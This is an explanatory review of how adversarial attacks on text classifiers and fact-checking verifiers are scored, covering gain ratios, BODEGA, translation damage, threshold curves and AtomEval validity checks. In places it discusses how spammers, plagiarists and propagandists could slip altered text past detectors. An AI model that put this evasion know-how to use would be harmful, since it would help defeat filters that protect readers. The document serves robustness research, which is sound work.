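A spammer can write each message from scratch, so there may be no original for the recipient to compare it with. Limits on the distance from an original then have little to do with the spammer's aims. The message must still deliver its payload, such as an advertisement or a link. Whether it must also look natural depends on the payload. A message that pretends to come from a bank has to look genuine, while an advertisement for illegal goods may work with obvious misspellings.

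Chen's experiments are weaker evidence about spam than about abuse. The spam filters were hard to beat even when the changes did not have to be imperceptible. ROCKET succeeded on only 1.1% of one spam dataset and 6.5% of the other, and no published attack exceeded 2.2% on either.

Visible tricks may also stop working over time, which a single experiment doesn't show. Gilmer and colleagues describe spam filtering as a repeated game in which the defender can train on the messages that got through. A filter could quickly learn to ignore 180 copies of "peace". The spammer may therefore have some reason to be subtle, but this would be more to hide the method from the filter's designers than to satisfy the recipient.

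A student who hands in a plagiarised essay has to deceive both the software and the teacher. This case gives the most support to Dyrmishi and colleagues, because clumsy synonyms may reveal the plagiarism. But the teacher sees only the altered essay, so it has to look like a student's own work, even if a comparison with the source would show obvious differences. The student benefits from a large distance from the source, since the software looks for overlap. A cap on the share of changed words would rule out a complete paraphrase, which is probably the best attack.

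Participants in the survey suspected 21% of the unaltered reviews. If teachers judged essays the same way and acted on every suspicion, they would accuse about one honest student in five.

When people knowingly share an illegal file, the readers are on the attacker's side. Readers of a pirated book may accept strange characters or broken formatting, so suspicion and detection rates are irrelevant. They care whether they can still read the book and whether it still says what the author wrote. An unchanged label is too weak a test, because a copy with half its adjectives replaced by antonyms could still count as pirated. The best test for this case is the third part of the survey, in which readers compare the two texts and judge whether the meaning is the same.

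In all of these cases, the attack can succeed even if a reader who has both versions can tell them apart. Requiring the versions to be indistinguishable would make more sense if the attacker had to alter someone else's text without its author noticing, for instance in a shared document. Researchers who adopt this requirement should describe such a case.

### When the right answer changes but the prediction does not

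All these surveys examined alterations that had changed the model's prediction. A model can also fail by keeping its prediction when the right answer changes. Chen, Ji and Evans studied this reverse failure in 2022. Writing f for the model and f\* for the ideal judge, the condition is

f(x′) = f(x) = f\*(x), but f\*(x′) ≠ f\*(x)

For a task with two labels and an original that the model classifies correctly, there are four possible outcomes:

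| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer stays the same | The model is correct | The model is wrong: a valid adversarial example |
| Right answer changes | The model is wrong: the reverse failure | The model is correct: an invalid "success" |

Zhou and colleagues define all four outcomes. They class the reverse failure as a misprediction but not a successful attack, because the altered text no longer has the original's meaning.

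The usual goal function can't find these failures because it counts an attack as successful only when the prediction changes. If "Skip the film" becomes "See the film" and a classifier still labels the review negative, the attack software records a failed attempt. Similarity limits make the problem worse when they work as intended, because they remove the alterations that should change the label. A model that gave the same answer for every input would appear perfectly robust to the standard attack.

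To find reverse failures, the researcher has to alter the text so that the right answer changes, confirm the new answer with readers, and then check whether the model gives it. The edit need not preserve the meaning, but the new label must be clear, so several readers should agree on it.

These failures matter for security too. A propagandist could take a true news report that a misinformation filter accepts and change one word to make it false. If the filter still accepts the report, the attack has worked without changing the prediction.

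## Can the change in the output and the change in the input be combined in one score?

An attack counts toward the success rate only if the prediction changes and the altered text stays within a limit. A text just outside the limit does not count, however badly the model errs on it. Some researchers have tried to avoid such limits by combining the sizes of both changes in one score. One proposal divides the output change by the input change, another adds the output change to the similarity of the inputs, and a third multiplies the two. These scores can rank the same attacks in opposite orders.

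### Adversarial gain

Henderson and colleagues took their score, adversarial gain, from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how systems respond to disturbances. An engineer calls a system stable if a small disturbance causes only a small response. For a model f, an original text x and an altered text x′,

gain = D_out(φ_out(f(x)), φ_out(f(x′))) / D_in(φ_in(x), φ_in(x′))

D_in and D_out are distances, and φ_in and φ_out are the feature spaces they are measured in. The researcher chooses all four. If the input distance is the number of changed words and the output distance is 1 for a new label and 0 otherwise, an attack that flips a label by changing two words has a gain of 1/2.

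The attacker may change any amount of the text, but a large change must have a large effect on the output to score well. The formula also works without an oracle, because it compares two outputs of the same model. However, gain measures how much the output changed, not whether it is wrong.

Henderson and colleagues decide whether a gain is suspicious by comparing it with the gain between real texts. They draw two random batches with no text in common, pair texts across the batches, and calculate the gain for each pair. They then resample the data 10,000 times (the bootstrap) to estimate the average gain and a confidence interval. If an altered text has a higher gain than this baseline, they consider the model more likely to have made a mistake.

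They tested the idea on two published attacks: the word version of HotFlip, against a sentiment classifier on SST-2, and Seq2Sick, against a summarizer on Gigaword. The input distance was either the cosine distance between InferSent embeddings or the number of words added or changed. For sentiment, the output distance was either the label step (1 or 0) or the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the classifier's two sets of probabilities, p and q:

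JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ), where m = (p + q) / 2

This is 0 if the probabilities are identical. Its maximum with natural logarithms, which match the paper's examples, is 0.69. For summaries, Henderson and colleagues used InferSent distance on both sides. The average gains, with confidence intervals, were:

| Task | Input distance | Output distance | Real pairs | Altered texts |
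|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | InferSent | Jensen-Shannon | 0.85 (0.79 to 0.91) | 13.75 (−1.93 to 25.32) |
| Sentiment | InferSent | Label step | 1.18 (1.10 to 1.27) | 22.6 (−3.96 to 42.5) |
| Sentiment | Word count | Label step | 0.018 (0.016 to 0.019) | 0.241 (0.227 to 0.255) |
| Sentiment | Word count | Jensen-Shannon | 0.008 (0.007 to 0.008) | 0.121 (0.115 to 0.127) |
| Summaries | InferSent | InferSent | 2.17 (2.14 to 2.20) | 134.62 (102.31 to 163.05) |

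The average gain of the altered texts is 13 to 62 times the baseline. Henderson and colleagues conclude that gain indicates reasonably well how effective an attack is and how vulnerable a model is, although they acknowledge that their distances are imperfect.

### Division by almost nothing

Much of the difference may come from a few texts with an input distance close to zero. In the Gigaword item about the Hamas prime minister, the attack replaced "hamas-led" with "gaza-israel". The two versions had an InferSent distance of 0.00 and the two summaries a distance of 0.46, which gave a gain of 4,693.82. Henderson and colleagues added a small constant, evidently 0.0001, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so the gain here is roughly the output distance divided by that constant. With a constant of 0.01, the gain would have been about 47.

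If 3% of the summaries had a gain like this one, they would account for the entire average of 134.62. A few texts seem to have dominated the sentiment averages too. Adding "fiorentino brio" to "a benign but forgettable sci fi diversion" flipped the label from negative to positive at an InferSent distance of 0.0, and the paper lists the gain as infinite. With the constant, the gain would be about 6,000 by Jensen-Shannon divergence and 10,000 by label step. If the experiment used all 1,821 sentences of the SST-2 test set, four such texts would contribute about 13.2 of the 13.75 average by Jensen-Shannon divergence and 22.0 of the 22.6 average by label step.

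A distance of exactly zero is odd when two words are new. Perhaps the encoder skipped them because it had no vectors for them. In that case, the highest gains in the study reflect gaps in InferSent's vocabulary rather than weaknesses in the victim models.

Two of the intervals also extend below zero, although the ratio, and therefore its average, can never be negative. This can happen when a bootstrap reflects the range of the resampled averages around the original average, instead of reporting the range itself, and a few huge values stretch that range upwards. Undoing the reflection for the first row gives resampled averages from about 2.2 to 29.4. The attack's average gain by this measure is therefore very uncertain, and a median would have been a safer summary.

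### Is the baseline a fair comparison?

Counting changed words avoids tiny denominators, because any alteration changes at least one word, and the resulting intervals are narrow. But this measure can give a correct response a high gain. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" should flip the label, and a classifier that flips it has a gain of 1/1, or 1. That is 55 times the baseline of 0.018, the gain of a typical real pair.

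The baseline is low because two random reviews have little in common. If their labels differ about half the time, an average of 0.018 implies that a typical pair differs by about 28 words, whereas an attack changes one or two. A fairer baseline would use pairs of real texts that differ as little as the original and altered texts do, but a random sample contains hardly any such pairs.

With the label step as the output distance, the baseline excludes almost no attack that flips the label. A flipped label has a gain of 1 divided by the number of changed words, which exceeds the baseline of 0.018 unless the attack changed at least 56 words, more than nearly any sentence in SST-2 contains. With InferSent, the gain from a flipped label exceeds the baseline of 1.18 at any distance below 0.85. The test is therefore close to checking whether the label changed, which is the criterion that gain was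 meant to improve on.

The average gain by word count is also closely related to the ordinary success rate. It seems to include failed attempts, in which case each failure contributes 0 and each one-word flip contributes 1. An average of 0.241 would then mean that the attack flipped 24% of the labels if it changed one word every time, or 48% if it changed two.

Jensen-Shannon divergence gives a more graded result, and Henderson and colleagues offer one example in its favour. The attack added "cram cheesy" to a review that ranked a film among an actor's best screen work, and the probability of a positive label fell from 1.00 to 0.34. The gain was 1.34, against 4.94 for the "unapologetically dumb" review. They describe 1.34 as close to the baseline of 0.85 and take this as a sign that the model may be right, since the added words may really have made the review less positive.

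The stated rule doesn't support this plausible reading, because 1.34 is above the baseline and well outside its interval of 0.79 to 0.91. That interval is also unsuitable for judging a single text, because it shows how precisely the researchers know the average gain of real pairs, not how widely individual gains vary. If a tenth of real pairs had gains above 1.34, for instance, the example would not be unusual.

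The summaries raise similar doubts. The Bundesliga item has a gain of 9.5, more than four times the baseline, so by this measure its new summary is probably a mistake, although it is acceptable. In a third item, the attack replaced 7 of 19 words in a sentence about South Korea's handball team with "beef". Henderson and colleagues argue that gain rightly allows the output to change more when the input changes this much. The gain was lower for this item, at 3.59, but still above the baseline, because InferSent measured a distance of only 0.15 between the original and the nonsensical version.

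Henderson and colleagues did not keep HotFlip's published limits either. They removed its minimum cosine similarity between words because, with that limit, the attack found something to try on only 95 texts. They also let the attack add words by overwriting the padding, the blank positions that fill out short inputs. These changes are consistent with their argument that gain needs no constraints, but they mean that the sentiment results describe a much looser attack than HotFlip, and that only the InferSent distance was left to lower the score of bad substitutions.

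Henderson and colleagues suggest several extensions they did not test. A text written from scratch has no original, so the nearest known texts could serve as the reference. For a targeted attack, the score could be the difference between the original's distance to the target and the altered text's distance to it. They also propose measuring the gain of human readers as a baseline for tasks where people stand in for the oracle.

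### A similar ratio for explanations

Some software explains a classifier's decision by giving each word a score for how much it contributed. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, tested whether an attacker can change these scores while leaving the prediction alone. Their measure is

k(x) = max over x′ of d(A(x′), A(x)) / d_s(x′, x)

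where A(x) is the list of word scores, d is based on the correlation between two such lists, and d_s is the distance between the texts. The maximum covers altered texts near x with the same predicted label, so a limit on the input remains in force.

A ratio works fairly well for comparing two alterations of the same text. One attack changed "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key", which removed almost all correlation between the word scores at a similarity of 0.98. Its ratio, k, was 30. A rival attack produced "newspaper the delete key", which had a smaller effect at a similarity of 0.80, and its k was 1.1. The first attack is clearly better, and it has the higher k.

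Ivankay and colleagues plot k against the share of words changed, up to 40%, and also report the area under that curve, rather than relying on one value of k. One of their input distances is the relative rise in perplexity, which is a poor denominator for k because it can be zero or negative. If the altered text were more predictable than the original, k would be negative.

### Adding similarity and damage

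In translation, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, propose that an attack should preserve meaning in the source language and destroy it in the target language. They measure the damage to the translation against a human reference translation y. If y_M is the model's translation of the original text and y′_M its translation of the altered text,

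d_tgt = (s(y, y_M) − s(y, y′_M)) / s(y, y_M)

where s is a similarity score from 0 to 1. If the new translation is at least as close to the reference as the old one, d_tgt is 0. For example, a fall in similarity from 0.60 to 0.45 is a relative damage of 0.25. The attack succeeds if

s_src + d_tgt > 1

where s_src is the similarity between the original and the altered source text. A damage of 0.25 is therefore enough if the source similarity is 0.80, but not if it is 0.70.

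This condition is closely related to gain. Subtracting s_src from both sides gives d_tgt > 1 − s_src, where 1 − s_src is the input distance on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack therefore succeeds if the ratio of damage to input distance is above 1. To measure the change in output, Henderson and colleagues compare the two outputs with each other, while Michel and colleagues compare each with the reference.

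Using the reference has a clear advantage when the output changes harmlessly. If a model replaces one good translation with another, gain registers a change even though there may be little or no damage. Using the reference also prevents an improvement in the translation from raising the attack's score.

But comparing with the reference can also miss an error. In one example, swapping letters in "C'était en Juillet 1969" changed the translation from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". The new translation is ungrammatical and omits the month, but the damage score is 0.00. The reference reads "This is from July, 1969", so the new translation lost a match on "July" but gained one on "is". Comparing the two translations directly would have detected the loss.

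The sum can also fail when the change reverses the meaning and the model translates the altered sentence correctly. Suppose an attacker changes one letter in "The film is not worth seeing" to get "The film is now worth seeing". The model's French translation changes from "Le film ne vaut pas la peine d'être vu" to "Le film vaut maintenant la peine d'être vu". Both translations are correct. If the first is also the reference, chrF gives a source similarity of 0.82 and a damage of 0.37, for a total of 1.19. The attack counts as a success because reversing the meaning changes more letters in French than in English.

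Michel and colleagues say their framework extends to classification, with an output score of 1 or 0, if researchers adapt the threshold. This is necessary because, with a threshold of 1, every change from a right label to a wrong one would count as a success unless the source similarity were exactly 0.

### Which measure agrees with readers?

Each of these scores depends on its similarity measure, so Michel and colleagues compared three measures with human judgement. Raters compared each of 900 French sentences with a version in which an attack had changed one, two or three words, and each of 1,200 English translations with its reference. They scored every pair from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning and well-formed). Two people rated each pair, and a third decided if they disagreed.

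The candidates were BLEU, chrF and METEOR, which matches words by their stems and synonyms as well as exactly. The table gives the correlation of each measure with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |
| French sources, all | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| French, any word substituted | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
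| French, near neighbour substituted | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| French, letters swapped | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |

chrF did best in every row, though its lead over METEOR in English was not statistically significant. Even so, a correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for only about a third of the variation in the French ratings (0.586² = 0.34). It did worst on swapped letters, perhaps because readers gave most of these typos similar ratings.

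Michel and colleagues then used chrF to compare three attacks, each of which replaced three words per sentence. The first could use any word in the vocabulary, and might change "Pourquoi" ("why") to "construisant" ("building"). The second could use only the ten nearest neighbours of each word, and the third could only swap letters inside a word to make one that the model didn't know, such as "Puorquoi". For one of their French-to-English models, the averages were:

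| Attack | Source similarity | Damage | Sum | Damage ÷ input distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.743 | 0.256 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| Near neighbour | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.928 | 0.68 |
| Swapped letters | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.102 | 1.76 |

The attack that could use any word would rank first if only damage to the output counted. Letter swapping ranks first by the sum, which seems right because "Puorquoi" is still readable, while "construisant" changes the question. Letter swapping was also the only attack whose sum stayed above 1 on average across all twelve combinations of model and language.

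chrF may favour this attack, since it gives credit for the letters that survive. Michel and colleagues checked the source similarities with METEOR and found that near neighbours scored higher than swapped letters for Czech and German, though not for French. The choice of measure can therefore decide which attack appears to preserve meaning better.

Results from adversarial training give some independent support for taking the source into account. When Michel and colleagues trained the French model only on sentences with swapped letters, the damage from that attack fell from 0.236 to 0.157, and ordinary translation quality barely changed. Training only on sentences with arbitrary substitutions left the model slightly more vulnerable to swapped letters (0.257) and lowered its chrF score on ordinary translations from 55.7 to 53.4. This is probably because the altered sentences no longer matched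 their reference translations.

Michel and colleagues recommend reporting source similarity and damage separately, and suggest the sum only for cases that require a single number.

### Multiplying: the BODEGA score

The BODEGA benchmark covers classifiers for hyperpartisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, designed its score because they saw no good way to choose a similarity threshold for such tasks. Nobody knows, for instance, how many words an attacker can swap in a real news report before it stops being credible. They therefore require a changed label and use similarity to measure the quality of the change:

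BODEGA score = label change × BLEURT × character similarity

The label change counts as 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't. BLEURT scores are limited to the range 0 to 1. Character similarity is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. The overall score is the average over all attacked texts, with failures counted as 0.

Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks against four classifiers on each task. On hyperpartisan news, five of the eight gave these averages:

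| Attack | Labels changed | BLEURT | Character similarity | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| PWWS | 79% | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| BAE | 60% | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| DeepWordBug | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| SCPN | 82% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

SCPN, which paraphrases whole sentences, ranks second by success rate but last by BODEGA score. The BODEGA score is clearly more sensible here. SCPN's character similarity is only 0.02, so it probably reduced whole articles to a few words, and a classifier that assigns a different label to such a fragment has hardly made an error.

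Character similarity would also lower the score of a good paraphrase. "The acting was flawless." has 24 characters and "Nobody in the cast put a foot wrong." has 36, so the edit distance is at least 12 and the character similarity at most 0.67. Even a perfect BLEURT score could not make up for this. The factor suits attacks that hide misspellings from readers, but it is irrelevant to a propagandist who is happy to reword a message.

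Attacks with similar products can also differ in how they succeed. PWWS and BAE have almost the same score, but PWWS changes many more labels, while BAE's successful examples stay closer to the original texts. Comparisons of victim models are ambiguous in the same way. In targeted attacks on fact-checking, the best score was 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against a version of Gemma, a much larger model. We can't tell from the scores alone whether Gemma changed its decision more often or after smaller alterations.

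Przybyła and colleagues hand-checked the 20 highest-scoring texts in each of four tasks, taken from BERT-Attack's results against the weakest classifier. They judged that 66 of the 80 (82.5%) had kept enough of their meaning. The other 14 were mostly rumours (8) and claims for fact-checking (5), where changing a name or a number can change the correct label. Lower-scoring texts were probably worse. In one example that the paper calls good-quality, the attack changed "Despite the hysteria of the left" to "Given the hysteria of the left". The sentence is probably still propaganda, but it makes a different argument.

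A later paper by two of the same researchers still uses the score but relies on it less. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, report that automatic similarity measures agreed poorly with human judgement in a contest based on BODEGA. They therefore had two linguists compare pairs of altered texts and choose which preserved the meaning better and which read more naturally.

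### Two cases that the scores rank differently

Suppose that one attack barely alters a text and barely moves the output, with an input distance of 0.05 and an output change of 0.10. Another alters the text heavily and has a large effect, with an input distance of 0.40 and an output change of 0.60. To compare all three scores, let the product use a graded output change instead of BODEGA's 1 or 0, and a single similarity of 1 minus the input distance:

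| Score | Small change | Large change | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio: output ÷ input | 2.0 | 1.5 | Small |
| Sum: similarity + output | 1.05 | 1.20 | Large |
| Product: similarity × output | 0.095 | 0.36 | Large |

Both attacks pass the test that Michel and colleagues propose, since their sums and ratios are all above 1. The scores disagree only on which attack is better, because they penalize changes to the input text by different amounts. At an input distance of 0.40, an attack needs an output change of 0.80 to match the small attack's ratio, 0.45 to match its sum, and only 0.16 to match its product.

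How to weigh the output change against the input change depends on the purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether a model overreacts to small input changes would care more about the first attack. Someone trying to get past a filter would have no use for it, because an output change of 0.10 rarely flips a decision. The second attack is more useful to them if the altered text still carries the message, which is uncertain at an input distance of 0.40.

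The scale of the input distance can also reverse a ranking by sum. Henderson and colleagues use 1 minus the cosine similarity, and Ivankay and colleagues use half of that. If the distances in the example came from the halved scale, they would be 0.10 and 0.80 on the full scale. The ratios would be 1.0 and 0.75, in the same order as before, but the sums would be 1.00 and 0.80, so the small change would now rank higher by sum.

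None of the three formulas can correct for a similarity measure that fails to detect a reversal in meaning. In the system that Frias audited, "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" had a cosine similarity of 0.96. If a classifier rightly gave the second instruction a completely different label, the ratio would be 25, the sum 1.96 and the product 0.96. This correct response would count as an outstanding attack under all three formulas. The ratio inflates the score most because it is the most sensitive to small distances, and an undetected reversal has a small distance by definition.

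### Success over a range of thresholds

Researchers can also keep the pass-or-fail test and report the success rate at many thresholds instead of one. For a minimum similarity τ,

success(τ) = share of attacked texts with a changed label and a similarity of at least τ

Plotted against τ, this gives a curve that can only fall as the limit gets stricter.

The BODEGA score, which is the average of label change times similarity, equals the area under such a curve from τ = 0 to τ = 1. A successful attack with a similarity of 0.6 counts at every threshold up to 0.6 and at none above, so it adds 0.6 to the area (before dividing by the number of texts). The score avoids choosing a threshold by weighting all of them equally, including unacceptably low ones such as 0.1.

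The curve would also show how PWWS and BAE differ on hyperpartisan news. Suppose every success had its attack's average similarity (BLEURT times character similarity), which is 0.47 for PWWS and 0.59 for BAE. At any threshold up to 0.47, the success rate would be 79% for PWWS and 60% for BAE. Above 0.47 and up to 0.59, BAE's rate would still be 60%, while PWWS's would fall to 0%. A reader who needs a similarity of at least 0.5 should therefore prefer BAE, although PWWS has the slightly higher score.

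Such reversals happen in practice with image classifiers. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) criticise the standard practice of ranking these classifiers by their accuracy at a single perturbation size ε. They instead search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image and plot, for each ε, the share of images that need a larger perturbation. When they varied ε beyond the usual value, 17 defended models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking. On ImageNet, a larger collection, all ten models moved by at least two places in the L∞ ranking.

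Scionis and colleagues nevertheless propose a single number too. It measures the gap between a model's curve and the best value that any model in the comparison achieves at each ε. This uses the whole curve, but adding a stronger model to the comparison can change the other models' scores.

Output thresholds need the same treatment when success is a matter of degree. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) alter an image so that a model describes a different image, the target. A language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and an attack succeeds if the rating is above 0.5. Against Kimi K2.5, two attacks they compared had almost the same average rating, 0.628 and 0.632, but success rates of 67.8% and 76.2%. Most of that gap must come from where the ratings fell relative to 0.5.

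Nie and colleagues therefore also varied the output threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, and found that their attack beat one rival over most of the range. They tested three perturbation sizes as well. Against Qwen 3.5, their attack led at the smallest size (59% to 49% for the next best) and the largest (83.2% to 77.9%), but a rival led at the middle size (75% to 71%), so testing only that size would have changed the ranking. The reversal could be chance, because the rates at the two smaller sizes are all whole numbers, which suggests about 100 images each.

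In text, researchers usually report a few averages side by side. Liang and colleagues, for example, report the success rate and the share of words changed separately. In one comparison on film-review sentences, PivotAttack succeeded on 51.5% of texts and changed 6.0% of the words, while LimeAttack succeeded on 48.8% and changed 5.1%. Separate figures are more informative than a combined score because readers can see the trade-off and apply their own priorities. But they don't show how many texts each attack could flip while changing at most, say, 5% of the words, which a comparison under equal limits requires.

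Curves would also help separate the effect of a stricter limit from that of a better model. Hauser and colleagues reduced TextFooler's success rate to 16.1% on AG-News and 13.7% on Yelp by comparing each text with the original and also training the model on additional altered data. If the thresholds were the same as in their test of the comparison alone, the stricter comparison accounts for 60 of the 69 points lost on AG-News but only 41 of the 77 lost on Yelp, even though the final rates are similar.

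Running an attack once and sorting its successes by similarity doesn't give a reliable curve. Most text attacks stop at the first alteration that flips the label, even if a closer one exists, so the curve would understate the success rate at strict limits. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, attacks found more acceptable texts when a minimum meaning score applied during the search. The attack should therefore run again at each threshold, or keep searching for a closer text after its first success, as the image attacks of Scionis and colleagues do. Both methods need more queries, so the query budget should be reported with the curve.

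## What counts as a valid success when a language model rewrites the whole text?

An attacker with a language model can rewrite a whole text instead of swapping words one at a time. The older measures then help little, because a rewrite can keep the original meaning with few of the same words, or change it with nearly all of them.

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used a language model to write two versions of each passage: a near-copy with a single wrong fact, such as "beryllium" for "magnesium", and a wordier rewrite meant to keep every fact. The originals averaged 116 words and the faithful rewrites 574, so turning a typical original into its faithful rewrite takes at least 458 word edits, while changing "magnesium" to "beryllium" takes six letter edits.

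Sentence similarity had the same problem, as Frias found with reversed instructions. On 8,327 test passages, a small embedding model gave the near-copies an average cosine of 0.992 and the faithful rewrites 0.827, and ranked the near-copy higher in 99.58% of cases. The rewrites' extra length explains part of this gap, but even among the quarter of rewrites that had grown the least, the near-copies scored 0.12 higher on average. After training on such examples, the model still ranked the near-copy higher about 71% of the time. Embedding models are particularly weak on numbers, and in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 of them averaged 0.54 accuracy on a search task that depended on numerical details, where guessing would give 0.5.

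Perplexity doesn't help much either, since language models write fluently whether or not they keep the facts.

### How AtomEval checks a rewrite

*AtomEval* replaces overall similarity with a test of whether the rewrite keeps each part of the original claim. It deals with fact verification, in which a model (the verifier) decides whether a passage of evidence supports or refutes a claim. The attacker starts with a false claim that the verifier correctly refutes, and rewrites the claim, but not the evidence, so that the verifier no longer refutes it.

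The claim "Reign Over Me is an American film made in 2010" is false, because the evidence gives the year as 2007. Mistral-7B, a small language model, changed the year to 2007 and added that some insiders put the filming in 2005. GPT-4.1 kept the 2010 date and attributed it to insider reports. Both rewrites changed the verifier's answer, so both count as successes under the usual rate, even though Mistral-7B's rewrite replaced the false date with the correct one.

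The check has three steps:

1. A language model trained for the purpose splits the original claim into "atoms", each with a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as dates, places, quantities and negations. Here the subject is *Reign Over Me*, the object is an American film, and 2010 is a modifier.
2. An entailment model decides whether each atom, written out as a sentence, follows from the rewrite. Separate rules check that dates, months, quantities and words such as "only" still match.
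3. The rewrite passes if every atom survives. Write H(C, C′) = 1 if the rewrite C′ of claim C passes, and 0 if not.

The validity-aware attack success rate (VASR) is then

VASR = (1/N) × Σ 1[V(C′, E) ≠ refuted] × H(C, C′)

where V is the verifier, E is the evidence, and N is the number of claims that the verifier refuted correctly before the attack. Without H, the formula gives the ordinary success rate.

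### Raw and valid success

The experiment used 400 refuted claims from FEVER, a dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrote every claim in five ways, for 4,000 rewrites in total. The verifiers were versions of Gemma-7B and BERT trained on FEVER, which had correctly refuted 375 and 331 of the original claims. The success rates in percent were:

| Rewriting | Generator | Gemma: raw | Gemma: similarity filter | Gemma: perplexity filter | Gemma: valid | BERT: raw | BERT: valid |
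|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colloquial wording | GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 12.5 | 2.4 | 12.7 | 10.3 |
| Colloquial wording | Mistral | 40.5 | 32.0 | 28.5 | 4.8 | 25.7 | 9.7 |
| Complex sentences | GPT-4.1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 57.1 | 51.7 |
| Complex sentences | Mistral | 68.3 | 44.5 | 68.0 | 8.8 | 90.0 | 15.1 |
| Mixed facts | GPT-4.1 | 16.5 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 8.3 | 31.1 | 13.3 |
| Mixed facts | Mistral | 37.1 | 16.3 | 32.0 | 4.3 | 58.6 | 14.2 |
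| Omission | GPT-4.1 | 41.1 | 40.3 | 20.5 | 2.1 | 25.1 | 1.5 |
| Omission | Mistral | 78.4 | 32.0 | 48.0 | 0.3 | 49.9 | 0.0 |
| Unsupported additions | GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Unsupported additions | Mistral | 41.9 | 29.6 | 40.8 | 6.7 | 39.0 | 12.7 |

The most extreme result is Mistral's omission attack on Gemma, with a raw success rate of 78.40% and a valid rate of 0.27%. Of the 294 rewrites that changed the verifier's answer, one passed the check. This gap is partly expected, because the attack removes or weakens facts and the check rejects rewrites that have lost any. Both verifiers also seem to have learned only the labels "supported" and "refuted". If so, they have no correct label for a rewrite that is too vague for the evidence to support or refute.

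The results for complex sentences are more informative because that attack isn't designed to remove anything. Against BERT, Mistral has a much higher raw success rate than GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1's valid success rate is more than three times Mistral's.

The filters keep successes with a similarity of at least 0.65 or a perplexity of at most 100. Both limits are loose, so a stricter one might seem to be the answer. The averages for three sets of successes against BERT suggest otherwise:

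| Rewriting | Generator | Similarity | Perplexity | Share that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | GPT-4.1 | 0.840 | 186 | 6.0% |
| Complex sentences | GPT-4.1 | 0.803 | 39 | 90.5% |
| Complex sentences | Mistral | 0.686 | 35 | 16.8% |

A higher similarity limit would tend to remove GPT-4.1's mostly valid complex sentences before its mostly invalid omissions. Perplexity can't separate the two sets of complex sentences. The perplexity filter also discarded four of GPT-4.1's 37 successful additions against BERT, although all 37 passed the validity check.

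In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 repaired 40 successful but invalid rewrites by restoring what they had lost. All 40 then passed the check, but only nine still fooled the verifier, so most of these attacks had apparently worked because they changed the claim. However, neither generator received feedback from the verifiers, so the low valid rates don't show how well an attacker could do by searching for valid rewrites.

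### The errors that remain

Two experts labelled 400 of the rewrites as valid or invalid, and the check agreed with their final labels on 87.50%. Its precision was 80.95% and its recall 94.44%, which imply these counts:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Experts say valid | 170 | 10 |
| Experts say invalid | 40 | 180 |

The check is therefore too lenient more often than too strict, accepting about 18% of invalid rewrites (40 of 220). This matters most for attacks whose successes are nearly all invalid. Mistral's complex sentences fooled Gemma 256 times, and 33 of these rewrites passed the check. If all 256 had been invalid and the check had accepted 18% of them, about 47 would have passed. The error rate must be lower for this attack, but most of the rewrites counted in its valid rate of 8.8% could still be mistakes.

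The check's errors may also depend on the attack. Judging by its name, the check's entailment model was trained partly on FEVER. Both verifiers were trained on FEVER too, so a rewrite that makes a verifier err may make the check err for the same reason.

Splitting the claim into atoms seems worthwhile. When the researchers judged the whole claim at once instead, agreement with the experts fell to 69.50%, mainly because many more invalid rewrites passed the check.

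### Why the test runs in one direction

Entailment is required only from the rewritten claim to the original. This makes sense when the original is false, because any claim that entails a false claim is also false. An attacker can therefore add material without making the claim true. For example, "Danger UXB is a desk used by the Royal Engineers" is false whatever desks the engineers used, because *Danger UXB* is a television series.

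For true claims, the direction would have to be reversed, because a true statement can lose details and stay true, but one false addition makes it false. Without that change, the check would allow such an addition, and the verifier's correct refutation would be counted as an error. Cosine similarity can't express either rule because it gives the same score in both directions, so it treats adding a fact like removing one.

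Even for false claims, the test can reject a rewrite that exposes a real error. "Danger UXB is a piece of furniture" is still false, so a verifier that accepted it would be wrong. But the rewrite fails because the test requires it to keep the original false claim, that *Danger UXB* is a desk, which is stricter than requiring the same correct answer.

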